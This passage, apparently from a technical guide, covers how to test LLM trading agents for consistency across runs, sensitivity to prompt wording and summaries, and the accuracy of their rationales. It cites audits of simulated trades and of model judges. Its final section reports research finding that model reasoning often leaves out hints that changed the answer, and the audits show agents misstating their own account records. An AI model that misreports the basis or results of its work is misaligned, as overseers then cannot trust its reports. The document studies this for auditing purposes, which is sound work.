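A tester who wants temperature zero may not get it. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's Claude models, but the requests left the temperature out, so Claude ran at Anthropic's default. Some reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, have no temperature parameter, as Yagubyan (2026) notes in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*

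In the Bitcoin results, changing the requested temperature made almost no difference to GPT-5.2's agreement, possibly because the service ignored the setting. It made a large difference to DeepSeek's agreement, so the setting probably took effect there. A tester can check whether a service applies the setting by repeatedly sending a prompt with many reasonable answers at both temperatures. The replies should vary much more at the higher one.

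A vendor can change the software around the model, as well as the model itself, without announcing it. Khatchadourian and Franco cite an incident that Anthropic reported in September 2025, in which a faulty version of the sampling code caused random anomalies in Claude's output, but only at certain batch sizes. Such a fault might change a label even though the customer had changed nothing. Making all the calls within a few minutes reduces the risk of an update between them, but the server's load can still vary.

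The program that extracts the label can also introduce errors. In Khatchadourian's tests, if this program found no valid decision in a reply, it recorded the last option on the task's list, and the logs do not show when this happened. Suppose a trading agent's list ends with hold. If the model recommends buying in two runs but breaks the required format in the second, the log shows buy and then hold, even though the model's recommendation did not change. If it breaks the format in every run, the log shows perfect agreement on hold.

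### When the agent fetches its own data

Many agents gather information with tools, such as a news search or a price database, before they decide. Two runs may start from the same prompt, but one may search for "Halden Tools results" and the other for "Halden Tools outlook". The model then works from different text in each run, so a later difference in the label is partly a response to different information.

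Yagubyan measured how much agents vary between runs when they use simulated tools that always give the same answer to the same request. Six models each did 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1.0, using ten such tools. One task was to find an email and schedule a meeting with its sender. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sequence of tools had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, while the details in the requests, such as search terms and dates, averaged 0.69. For deliberately vague tasks, the average for details was 0.52.

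Because the tools never varied, the differences must have come from the models and the services that ran them. But the experiment can't separate the effects of random sampling from those of rounding errors at a temperature of 1.0. Yagubyan also reports that 60% of first differences between runs arose within the first two steps. This is only weak evidence that early steps are especially unstable, because even the hardest tasks took just three tool calls on average.

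Varying the details did not make these agents noticeably more likely to fail, since many different search terms led to the same contact or email. Such variation may matter more in trading, where a slightly different search can return different news.

In Khatchadourian's data, an agent's sequence of tool calls and its decision often varied separately. On data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but called its tools in the same order in only 26%. Conversely, GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller version of GPT-OSS-120B, used the same sequence of tools on every run of three transaction cases but did not always reach the same decision.

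An agent can also act differently across runs that produce the same label. In one case, a trade record showed a negative price. Claude decided to quarantine it on all three runs but called a tool to alert a human on only one.

### Why the label changes from one day to the next

Zhang and colleagues also describe models that buy one day and sell the next, which they call irrational. This differs from disagreement between runs because prices and indicators have changed overnight. An agent that would return buy on every call on Monday and sell on every call on Tuesday is reacting to the new data, whether or not the reaction is sensible. If repeated calls would split between buy and hold in the same proportions on both days, a change in label from one day to the next is only noise.

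Repeated calls on each day can separate the two. Let p_k be the share of Monday's calls that return label k, and q_k the share of Tuesday's. A Monday call and a Tuesday call return different labels with probability

D = 1 − Σ_k p_k q_k

Two calls on the same day also disagree at some rate. If R is the average of Monday's and Tuesday's rates, then

D − R = ½ Σ_k (p_k − q_k)²

The difference between the overnight change rate and the same-day disagreement rate is zero when new data leave the shares of buy and hold calls unchanged. Suppose Monday's calls split 70% buy and 30% hold, and Tuesday's split 60% and 40%. The label then changes overnight 46% of the time, but two calls on the same day disagree 45% of the time on average, so almost all of the change is noise. If the split instead moves from 95% buy to 95% hold, the label changes about 90% of the time, compared with 9.5% for two calls on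 the same day, so most of the change is a reaction to the data.

Zhang and colleagues have five runs for each day, enough for a rough version of this comparison, but they do not report one. They claim that listing past actions or setting a minimum holding period did not stop the reversals, but the appendix they cite covers only repeated runs and the two temperatures. It doesn't report how many reversals occurred on neighbouring days or compare prompts with and without these rules. The researchers' explanations for the reversals are therefore conjectures.

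The lack of memory that they blame can't explain why runs with identical inputs disagree, because a rule without memory can still give the same answer every time. It could explain reversals between days, but these reportedly continued even when the prompt listed past actions, which suggests that lack of memory isn't the main cause. Memory also had little value in the Bitcoin test because trading was free, so the best choice depended on what the price was likely to do next, not on what the agent did the day before.

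Reversals are expensive because each one incurs a trading fee. At 0.1% per trade, the rate used in the paper's tests of written trading rules, an agent that switched between Bitcoin and cash every day for a year would lose about 31% of its money to fees.

Another of their explanations is that the model has to turn continuous indicators into three labels. If it treats a relative strength index of 70 as the point at which to sell, a move from 69.9 to 70.1 changes the label. This is plausible, but it applies to any rule with a threshold. The hold label should also soften the effect, because an agent that buys below 30, sells above 70 and holds in between can't go from buy to sell on a tiny move. A researcher could test the explanation by changing one indicator in small steps, calling the model several times at each step, and checking whether the label changes at a clear point or varies over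 a wide range.

The researchers also argue that the model picks the most reasonable label for the day instead of planning trades to make money over time. Their experiment can't show this, because with free trading and all-or-nothing positions, judging each day separately is a sensible way to plan. A better test would state a trading fee in the prompt and raise it in steps. An agent that takes future costs into account should trade less as the fee rises.

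## How much do labels change when the wording, the summary or the model changes?

A label can change even when the investment case stays much the same. Swapping a few synonyms usually changes few labels, but restructuring the prompt, replacing a document with a summary or switching to another model can change many more. A tester has to compare each effect with the re-run flip rate.

*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) shows how to make that comparison. The researchers asked several models what share of a household's portfolio should be in stocks. Sending the same prompt twice moved the recommended share by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing only the household's answer to a question about risk moved it by 10.5 to 16.3 points. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the effect of the risk answer stayed between 11.8 and 13.4 points across four versions of the prompt, so the model's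 use of that answer hardly depended on the wording. The recommended share itself could still have shifted, because a version that raised it by five points for every household would leave that effect unchanged.

### Wording and order

Wording mattered more in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which compared several versions of an investor prompt with the same intended meaning. Replacing words with synonyms moved the model's ratings by about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points, and the version with restructured clauses differed from the others by 8 to 28 points. If an agent buys whenever its rating is above 60, a rewording that adds 16 points would make it buy every share it originally rated between 44 and 60.

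*Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) found a smaller effect of wording when it simulated traders reacting to European Central Bank press conferences. It tested 15 rewordings of one prompt, ten of them minor, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and concluded that differences between the conferences probably mattered more than differences in wording. Its measure describes the traders as a group, so individual traders' answers may have changed more than the group's.

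Models also tend to favour options near the top of a long list, though the order shouldn't matter. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that this preference grew as the list got longer, even though correct answers were evenly spread. Reversing the numbers attached to the options showed that position mattered more than the number. The tasks were general, but an agent picking a few shares from a long watchlist faces a similar choice.

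*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that when there are only two investments to choose from, their order matters mainly when they are almost equally attractive. If being listed first adds b points to an option's score, swapping the order at a temperature of zero changes the choice only when the two options' scores without that bonus are less than b points apart. A tester who uses only clear-cut cases could therefore miss the bias.

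Renaming a label can change the question. "Hold" might mean keeping the shares, doing nothing, or expecting the price to stay about the same. A model that answers differently when "neutral" replaces "hold" may be answering a different question, so a fair test would give both words the same written definition.

### Reading a summary instead of the full text

Agents often work from summaries because full company reports are long and expensive to process. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how summarising affects the label. They used 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings-call transcripts, all from S&P 100 companies in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. Four models summarised each document in 20 bullet points, about 4% to 5% of the original length.

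A separate model then read either the full text or the summary. It estimated the probability that the share would return less than −5% over the next quarter (bear), more than +5% (bull) or something in between (neutral). The researchers instructed it to ignore the share price and any outside knowledge of the company, so the label is an interpretation of the document, not a full trading decision. They averaged the probabilities from three readings of each text and took the most probable label. A flip is any change in that label, so bull to neutral counts as much as bull to bear.

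The main decision model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the researchers repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how often the label differed from the original full-text label. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the summaries in the second and third rows.

| What the decision model read | Filings, Gemini | Filings, Claude | Calls, Gemini | Calls, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text again | 11.0% | about 3% | 8.8% | about 3% |
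| Plain summary | 33.0% | 29.9% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| Summary from a better prompt | 21.3% | 21.1% | 22.2% | 21.9% |
| Audited summary | 20.3% | 18.7% | 18.5% | 21.2% |

Claude's full-text figures are derived from the two decision models' averages, which were 7.0% for filings and 5.7% for calls. Claude changed its label much less often than Gemini when it reread the same document, but almost as often when it read a summary instead. A low flip rate on re-runs is therefore little assurance that the label will stay the same when the input changes.

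Averaging three readings also hides some of the noise. Two single Gemini readings of the same full text gave different labels for 16.3% of filings and 15.0% of calls. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.74 for filings and 0.72 for calls, well above the estimate of about 0.4 for GPT-5.2 in the Bitcoin test.

Longer summaries helped only a little. Lee and colleagues varied the length from 5 to 40 bullet points on a subset of 150 documents, and Gemini's flip rate stayed well above its re-reading rate at every length. Software that shortens text by deleting less informative words did worse than the summaries. One such program changed Claude's label on 68.7% of calls, close to the 66.7% expected if labels were assigned at random and all three were equally likely.

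### Why true summaries change the label

An accurate summary can still give a different impression from the original report. Suppose Halden Tools reports that revenue rose 4% and that most of the increase came from a single order. A summary that keeps only the growth figure makes the company look stronger than the report did.

Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern by splitting the documents into facts. A model classified each fact as a headline result, context that affects how to read a result, or boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. The researchers then added some of the missing facts to summaries that had flipped the label. Adding context restored the original label for 37% of these filings, compared with 16% to 19% for boilerplate or random facts. For calls, adding context restored 33%, compared with 19% to 27% for the other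 facts. Missing context explains some of the flips, but most remained after the researchers added it.

A summary, unlike a paraphrase, removes evidence, so a label that changes after summarization may still be reasonable. It may even be better than the original label if the full text contains a lot of distracting detail. In a trial inside a commercial forecasting product, forecasts made from audited summaries had an 8.3% higher correlation with later returns than forecasts made from the full documents. The researchers withheld the underlying figures as commercially confidential, so the size of the practical benefit is unclear.

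### Does auditing the summary help?

The better prompt in the table tells the summarising model that another model will choose a label from its bullet points alone. It asks for the comparisons and caveats that explain each figure, and for a summary that supports the same decision as the source. This prompt cut Gemini's flip rate on filings by 11.7 percentage points, but its effect on calls was small enough to be due to chance. But the summarising model has to judge which decision the document supports, and if it judges wrongly, its choice of facts will pass the mistake on to the labelling model.

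The proposed audit also checks summaries against the source. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash each write a summary using the better prompt. An agent finds claims on which the summaries differ, searches the original document for the relevant words and reads short passages around them. It must make at least four such checks before choosing the summary that overstates the source less. If the summaries tie, it chooses the one that covers the important points better.

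In one example, Lockheed Martin's management said it could not yet put a figure on the opportunity from Golden Dome, a US missile-defence project. One summary described the project as a main source of new upside, and Gemini labelled the company "bull". The other summary kept the uncertainty and a warning about older programmes, and Gemini labelled the company "neutral", as it had when given the full transcript. The audit chose the second summary without access to any of these labels.

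Compared with plain summaries, the audit reduced flips from 31.5% to 19.5% on filings and from 24.9% to 19.9% on calls, averaged over both decision models. Most of the improvement on filings came from the better prompt. With Gemini, the audit improved on that prompt by 1.0 point on filings and 3.7 points on calls, but neither gain was statistically significant. On calls, the audit did beat a random choice between the same two summaries by 3.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.4). The audit must choose one summary whole, so it can't restore a caveat missing from both.

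### Swapping one model for another

Which model writes the summary also affects the label. When two of the four models summarised the same document, their summaries led to different labels about a quarter of the time. Some of this disagreement is re-reading noise, and two summaries by the same model might also lead to different labels. But some models' summaries tended to move the label towards bear and others' towards bull, which random variation alone would not explain.

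Models also disagree when they read the same full text. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) tested seven inexpensive models from different companies on executives' answers in 1,946 earnings calls held by S&P 500 firms in 2024. Each model scored every call on 13 measures, including sentiment, clarity and political risk, with identical instructions and a temperature of zero. The rank correlation between models, which is 1 if two models put the calls in the same order and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated, averaged 0.52 across the measures. It was 0.85 for sentiment, the measure closest to a trading label, but only 0.32 for integrity.

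Even a correlation of 0.85 leaves room for many different labels. Suppose each of two models buys the half of the companies that it scores highest. If the scores follow bell curves and r is the rank correlation, the models disagree on this share of companies:

arccos(2 sin(πr / 6)) / π

That is about 17% for a correlation of 0.85 and 32% for 0.52. A fixed cut-off, such as buying whenever the score is above 0.5, would usually produce more disagreement, because some models score consistently higher than others. On average, these consistent differences accounted for 33% of the variation in scores, differences between calls that the models agreed on for 34%, and models' different reactions to particular calls for 32%. Each model scored each call only once, so the last figure includes random variation between runs.

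More precise instructions didn't necessarily help. For one measure, the models had to count specific details, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide by the total word count. Their rankings had a correlation of only 0.23, the lowest of any measure. Some models put the total at a tenth of the true word count, and one put it at more than double. Replacing their totals with the true count raised the correlation to 0.47. An agent that needs a ratio should leave the counting and division to ordinary code.

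Newer models agree somewhat more. Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 of the calls with GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash and compared the results with those of the older models from the same two companies.

| Measure | Correlation, older pair | Correlation, newer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Management clarity | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Share of specific details | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The newer models' figures for the share of specific details were also closer to a count by conventional software, so the models seem to have become more accurate as well as more alike. Greater agreement on sentiment and clarity doesn't show greater accuracy, since all the models could be making the same error. The test covered only two companies, so we don't know whether the other five have converged.

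Swapping models can also change a trading decision. All three models that Wang and Saxena tested sold on a fake press release, but they reacted differently to two other false reports. DeepSeek sold in 99% of decisions on each, and Gemini in 96% and 90%. Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions and nearly always replied that the news needed confirmation. Random variation between runs can't explain the difference, because each model returned the same label almost every time.

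### Alpha Arena: 158 trades or 1,418

The start-up Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a live trading contest for AI models. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* (May 2026) reports that eight models each received $10,000 in each of four two-week contests in US technology shares. In one contest, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini would bet on falling ones, and Qwen would borrow heavily.

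A ninefold difference in trading probably reflects some real difference between the models. But each model ran only once in each contest, so the results can't show how much of the gap would persist in a second run. Let σ_m² be the variance between models and σ_r² the variance between runs of the same model. The spread of results in a contest with one run per model estimates only their sum:

σ_m² + σ_r²

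Qwen's 1,418 trades aren't independent tests of its behaviour because, as in the Bitcoin test, a few early decisions can affect everything that follows. The four contests also had different instructions, so they aren't repeats of one experiment. In one, the models knew how their rivals were doing, and in another they had to use high leverage. If Qwen traded far more than Grok in all four, that would be better evidence of a lasting difference, but Bloomberg gives trade counts for only one.

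Profits are even harder to interpret. Only six of the 32 results were positive. Suppose all eight models were equally good, each with an independent 6-in-32 chance of making a profit in each contest. There would still be about a 76% chance that at least one model made a profit in two or more of its four contests and so looked skilled.

The prompt may matter too. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that the behaviour of six models in an earlier contest was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so a ranking under one prompt might change under another. To separate these effects, Nof1 would need to run several copies of each model at the same time under each version of the prompt.

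### When the evidence changes and the label does not

An agent can also be too steady, for example by still returning "buy" on every call after Halden Tools halves its profit forecast. A study by the MIT finance professor Andrew Lo and colleagues doesn't show that capable models increasingly behave this way, although the newsletter article *The downside of AI for investment analysis* cites it for that claim.

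Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied a share's momentum, its volatility, analysts' views and the gap between its price and its fundamental value. They averaged five answers per model for each scenario. For each model, they then estimated how strongly its action a depended on the gap G, and calculated what was left over:

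r = a − (β₀ + β₁G)

The researchers compared these remainders between models and found that they were more similar for pairs of more capable models. These models tended to react more alike to the same scenario, for example by buying when momentum was strong. This similarity doesn't measure whether one model kept the same label across scenarios. A model that gave the same answer all 64 times would have a remainder of zero every time, so its correlation with other models could not be calculated.

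The link with capability is uncertain. If weaker models give noisier answers, their correlations will be lower even if they react to momentum in the same way. The analysis also used 21 pairs from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would.

In a separate market simulation, the models did respond to relevant evidence. The share's fundamental value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. When the prompt also contained a mixture of ordinary market comments, every order from the three models tested pushed the price towards the fundamental value. Ross and colleagues then replaced the comments with eight claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. The proportion of orders in that direction fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

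Those wrong orders followed from the false comments. If a displayed value of $120 is 25% to 30% too high, the share is worth about $92 to $96, so selling at $100 makes sense. The models erred by relying on the comments instead of the displayed value.

In a clearer case of fixed output, Boustanifar and Mansouri found that the models from Anthropic and Alibaba gave a political-risk score of exactly zero to more than 99% of the earnings calls, while each of the other five gave a nonzero score to 12% to 42% of them. In Best Buy's November 2024 call, executives discussed the effect of import tariffs. OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and scored the political risk at 0.75, while Alibaba's Qwen mentioned them in its written reason but gave a score of zero. The prompt told the models to return zero unless the text referred explicitly to political risk, and the Anthropic and Alibaba models may have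 applied this very strictly.

Some of a model's outputs can be more stable than others. In *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol predicted how actively individual investors would trade and which shares they would choose. Its predictions of activity depended mainly on the investor's recent trades. Withholding any one type of information, such as the portfolio or market conditions, changed more than half of the predicted lists of shares. Some of those lists would probably have changed if the model had been run again with the same information, so that figure overstates the effect of withholding it.

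Whether a label should stay the same depends on what changed. In Wang and Saxena's test, all three models sold on the fake press release every time, whatever the price had done over the previous five minutes and whether or not the position was losing money. The loss shouldn't affect the decision, since the price an investor originally paid doesn't affect what the share will do next. Selling regardless of the recent price change is harder to defend, because if alarming news has been public for several minutes and the price has barely moved, other traders may have good reason to doubt it.

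## Are the facts and figures in the rationale true?

Trading agents often misstate or misuse the facts they cite. In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) audited 1,384 simulated trades in Chinese shares and found a problem with the cited evidence in 29% of them. In 44%, the rationale ignored or only partly addressed an important fact that was available at the time. In small tests, newer models cited their sources more accurately but still left out important facts.

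### Five kinds of error

The earlier prompt for the invented company Halden Tools listed five closing prices from $41.20 to $44.00, a relative strength index of 71, quarterly revenue of $310 million (up 4%) and an unchanged forecast. A rationale based on it could go wrong in several ways:

| Error | Claim in the rationale | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented figure or event | "The company has announced a share buyback." | Nothing in the inputs mentions one. |
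| Stale figure presented as current | "Revenue in the latest quarter was $298 million." | That was the figure a year earlier. |
| Correct figure misread | "An index of 71 shows that the share is oversold." | A figure above 70 usually suggests that a share has risen too fast, not fallen too far. |
| Arithmetic mistake | "The share has gained 9% over the five closes." | A rise from $41.20 to $44.00 is 6.8%. |
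| Unsupported conclusion | "The forecast is unchanged, so profits will beat it." | An unchanged forecast gives no reason to expect that. |

An auditor can detect most of these errors by checking the inputs or redoing a calculation. Unsupported conclusions take more judgement to identify, because two competent analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts.

A rationale that accurately repeats a false news item is a separate problem. Wang and Saxena's test, for example, included a fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the US company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000. If a model quoted the release correctly, comparing its rationale with the inputs would reveal no error. The auditor would have to check the source itself, for example by looking for confirmation elsewhere. It therefore helps to record separately whether the inputs support a claim and whether the claim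 is true.

### Ten months of stock scores

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) describes many such errors from a live test. Both researchers work at Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score every share in Spain's IBEX 35 index from 0 to 1, based on how well it should do over the next month. The models could search the web.

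The simplest of the three prompts let the model choose its method. The second, a structured prompt, specified six weighted categories, such as valuation and growth, with two measures in each. In the third version, which the researchers call chain-of-thought, a person reviewed the structured answer and had the model correct the mistakes.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk sort the errors into four categories:

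- **Data retrieval:** One model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, to score the Spanish company Amadeus IT. Another result combined earnings from 2025 with a share price from 2024.
- **Financial interpretation:** Models treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign, though it can mean that a share is cheap.
- **Calculation:** One weighted score came out at 0.71 when the correct answer was 0.56.
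- **Reasoning about its own work:** A model admitted that its figure for a company's return on equity was wrong, then kept using it.

Some calculation errors are obvious even without the underlying data, because an average can't lie outside the range of the numbers it combines. In the structured prompt, the price-to-earnings score made up 60% of the valuation score and the price-to-book score 40%. Scores of 0.50 and 0.65 would therefore give 0.56, and 0.71 would be impossible. Several category scores in the study fell outside the range of the scores they combined.

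Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk give no error rates because they think the rates depend too heavily on the prompt, the model and the randomness of its replies. But that variation is a reason to report a separate rate for each model and prompt, measured over repeated calls. Without counts, the study shows which errors occur but not how common they are. The researchers also believe that errors became rarer over the ten months, but they give no figures for this.

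Correcting the errors didn't clearly improve the forecasts. Averaged over the four models, forecasts from the structured prompt were right about whether a share would beat the index 57.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the human-corrected version. A portfolio that bought the five highest-scoring shares and bet against the five lowest beat the index by 3.0% a month after correction, compared with 2.2% before, but the test covered only ten months.

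### An audit of 1,384 trades

Liu and colleagues do provide counts. They gave each of 13 models 1 million yuan of pretend money and let it trade ten stocks on Shanghai's STAR Market three times a day from March 2 to June 30, 2026. Each model had to file a report with its sources, trades and reasons. GPT-5.1 never traded.

Four of the audit's checks concern the content of these reports:

- **R** compares the report with its cited sources. A trade fails if the report invents or distorts a fact, or if the source contradicts the argument or the trade. One report described a profit forecast as earnings the company had already made.
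- **K** looks for important facts that the report did not properly address. For example, a report might cite revenue growth as a reason to buy but ignore a large loss in the same document.
- **D** compares claims about the agent's own account, such as its holdings, costs and profits, with the account records.
- **Temp** takes two successive trades in the same share and asks whether the reports and records explain the change. It has nothing to do with the temperature setting.

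In the table, a gap is either a confirmed defect or a case in which the saved records were insufficient to decide.

| Check | Records | Gaps | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1,384 trades | 399 (28.8%) | 392 (28.3%) |
| K | 1,384 trades | 613 (44.3%) | 560 (40.5%) |
| D | 867 trades with account claims | 164 (18.9%) | 147 (17.0%) |
| Temp | 1,293 pairs of trades | 97 (7.5%) | 70 (5.4%) |

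The R figure includes cases where the cited facts were accurate but did not support the trade, such as a sale based on good news, so it is not a hallucination rate. A report can also fail K when every claim in it is true. Altogether, 849 trades (61%) had a gap on R, K or both.

The human judges saw only material saved at the time of the decision: the report, the trade, news, company announcements and account records. They did not see later prices, so a lucky trade could not look better reasoned than it was. For K, they first listed the important facts about each share without seeing the model's report or its trade. They then froze the list and checked which facts the report had addressed, so a persuasive report could not influence what they considered important. However, they compiled the list mostly from headlines and short summaries, so they could have missed an important detail deep in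 a filing.

Two of the researchers, both with a background in finance, judged every trade independently. They agreed on 94% to 97% of labels, depending on the check, and kept those labels without further review, so any mistake they shared would have remained in the results. Two outside financial analysts then joined them to settle the rest. The final labels matched one researcher's original labels about 99% of the time and the other's about 96%, so the group usually sided with the first researcher when the two disagreed.

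The models differed widely. GPT-5.2 had a gap on R in 12.6% of its trades, compared with 49.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku also made almost half of the confirmed errors about the account, 71 of 147. Qwen3 235B's reports misdescribed its trades in a quarter of the decision periods in which it traded. Each model ran only once, though, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

A model can also have a low error count because it makes few claims. Haiku made a checkable claim about its account in 97% of its trades, but DeepSeek V3.1 did so in only 24%. DeepSeek V3.1's perfect score on D is based on 12 trades. If its true error rate were 20%, it would still have had about a 7% chance of making no errors in those 12.

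Newer models made fewer factual errors. GPT-6 Sol made no errors about its account in 96 trades over the same period, but 41 of those trades (43%) had a gap on R or K. Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ten past decisions each. All 20 results passed R, but GPT-6 Astra did not address important facts in two cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in five. This small sample suggests that omissions are now more common than factual errors.

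Profit was a poor indicator of these problems. Claude Opus 4.5 earned the highest return in the main test, 10.8%, although 60% of its trades had a gap on R or K. GPT-5.2 had the lowest share of such trades, 46%, but lost 1.4%. When Liu and colleagues replayed the accounts without the trades that had gaps, the average return rose by 8.9 percentage points. Removing the same number of purchases and sales at random raised it by 5.3 points on average, and by more than 11 points in some replays, so chance could explain the difference between the two gains.

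### Good reasons for each share, but not for both

A rationale can describe every share accurately and still fail to justify the portfolio. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro divide money among 51 large US shares in 40 hourly decisions. GPT-5.5 repeatedly chose large positions in both GOOGL and GOOG, two classes of shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Their hourly returns had a correlation of 0.994, so they were almost the same investment.

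In one hour, GPT-5.5 set a combined target of 160% of the portfolio for the two shares, and fixed risk limits outside the model cut this to 9.5%. GPT-5.5 did much the same with the oil companies Exxon Mobil and Chevron, and Gemini did so with the home-improvement chains Home Depot and Lowe's. The rationales mostly named each share and cited its momentum, and they rarely mentioned that the two shares in a pair moved together.

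If two shares are equally volatile and an investor splits money evenly between them, the volatility of the pair relative to that of one share is

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

where ρ is their correlation. At 0.994, holding both classes of Alphabet share reduces volatility by only about 0.15%. At 0.22, roughly the average strength of correlation among the 51 shares, the reduction would be about 22%. Citing momentum in both GOOGL and GOOG therefore counts nearly the same evidence twice.

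Checking each claim separately would not reveal this problem, so the auditor also has to check whether the claims together justify the combined position. Xue gives examples but doesn't report how often the models chose such pairs. The targets above 100% also suggest that GPT-5.5 may not have treated its numbers as shares of one portfolio.

### How to check a rationale claim by claim

An auditor can measure how much of a rationale is supported by checking each claim in turn:

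1. **Freeze the inputs.** Save everything the model received, including search results and the account balance, with dates and times. Otherwise, an auditor may be unable to tell an invented figure from one that a website later corrected.
2. **Split the rationale into claims.** Each claim should be small enough to check separately. "Revenue rose 4% to $310 million" contains two.
3. **Match each claim to a dated source.** Open the source, because, as Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk warn, models can cite documents that don't exist or misread real ones. Check that the date and the reporting period fit the claim. A true claim that isn't in the inputs still counts as unsupported, though the model may have remembered it from training.
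4. **Recompute the numbers.** Use ordinary code for percentages, averages and account totals.
5. **Count the unsupported claims.** Include contradicted claims, and report the total number checked as well.

Suppose the Halden agent returns buy with this rationale: "Revenue grew 4%. The company raised its forecast. The share has gained 9% over the five closes. The index of 71 shows that it is oversold. We have enough cash for 100 more shares."

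| Claim | Source or calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew 4% | Company news from the day of the decision | Supported |
| The company raised its forecast | The same news reports an unchanged forecast | Contradicted |
| The share gained 9% | ($44.00 − $41.20) / $41.20 = 6.8% | Arithmetic mistake |
| An index of 71 means oversold | The figure is right, but its usual meaning is the opposite | Misread |
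| There is cash for 100 shares | 100 × $44 = $4,400, and the account holds $5,000 | Supported |

Three of the five claims fail, or 60%. If the auditor split the fourth claim into the figure and its meaning, three of six would fail, or 50%. Auditors should therefore set the rules for splitting claims before they start.

Longer rationales are more likely to contain an error even if each claim is equally reliable. If each of n claims has an independent probability p of being wrong, the chance that the rationale contains at least one error is

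1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 5% error rate per claim, that is about 23% for five claims and 40% for ten.

The count also doesn't capture omissions. If the agent deleted its three false claims, the remaining two would both pass, but the index of 71, which is a reason not to buy, would be missing from the rationale. To detect this, the auditor can use the method behind K and list the important facts before reading the rationale.

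### What model judges miss

Checking claims by hand is slow, so Liu and colleagues tested whether models could do it. They gave GPT-6 Pro and GPT-6 Astra the same source material as the human judges, along with 12 worked examples. The table shows how often each model's labels matched the expert consensus, and how often the two researchers originally agreed with each other.

| Check | Two researchers | GPT-6 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
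|---|---|---|---|
| R | 95.8% | 92.5% | 90.7% |
| K | 97.2% | 98.5% | 96.1% |
| D | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.2% |
| Temp | 94.5% | 92.9% | 94.8% |

High agreement can hide many missed gaps when gaps are rare. On Temp, a judge that passed every pair of trades would match the experts 92.6% of the time, almost as often as GPT-6 Pro. The paper also reports an F1 score for gaps, which combines missed gaps and false alarms. If a judge finds T gaps, misses M and wrongly flags W, then

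F1 = 2T / (2T + M + W)

GPT-6 Pro had an F1 score of 0.442 on Temp and disagreed with the experts on 91 pairs, so it must have found 36 of the 95 gaps, missed 59 and raised 32 false alarms. By the same calculation, Astra missed 22 and raised 45 false alarms. On R, the models missed about 28 and 33 of 395 gaps but wrongly flagged about 75 and 95 trades, so most of their disagreements with the experts about cited evidence were false alarms.

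The strong results on K are less impressive than they look because people had already drawn up the list of important facts. The models only had to check whether each report addressed those facts, so the test doesn't show whether a model could have drawn up the list itself.

A model judge will also pass a false news item if it can check the item only against the false source. If it misreads a financial ratio in the same way as the trading agent, it will miss the error.

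Fixed rules can catch some errors without a model judge. Xue used a program to look for claims that the saved prompt could not support, such as a mention of company earnings when the model received only prices. The program gave high scores for unsupported claims to 18 of 52 decisions by one unnamed model and 3 of 52 by another. Xue did not compare these scores with human judgements, so the accuracy of the scores is unknown.

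Even a rationale that passes every check may not explain the decision. The same true facts can support more than one label, and the label may depend on something the rationale doesn't mention, as in the earlier example where the Halden agent cited revenue but reacted to prices.

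## Does the rationale give the real basis of the decision?

Language models often omit from their reasoning something that changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) planted hints in questions for 12 reasoning models. When a hint influenced an answer, the reasoning did not acknowledge it about 30% of the time. The rate for trading is unknown. No published study appears to have run a properly controlled test that removes the evidence a current trading agent cites and counts how many labels change.

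In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is only whether an explanation convinces people. "Revenue grew 4% and the share has closed higher four days running" is a plausible reason to buy Halden Tools, even if neither fact affected the label.

Some trading research uses "faithful" to mean that sources support the rationale. Three raters scored the trading agent *AlphaQuanter* (2025) on whether the data it had fetched supported its main claims, and the paper calls this a faithfulness analysis. *Trading-R1* (2025) trains a model with rewards for claims that include a quotation and a source. Both methods help against invented facts, but neither shows what produced the label.

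### Removing or reversing the cited evidence

The most direct test edits the input:

1. Save the full prompt, the label and the rationale.
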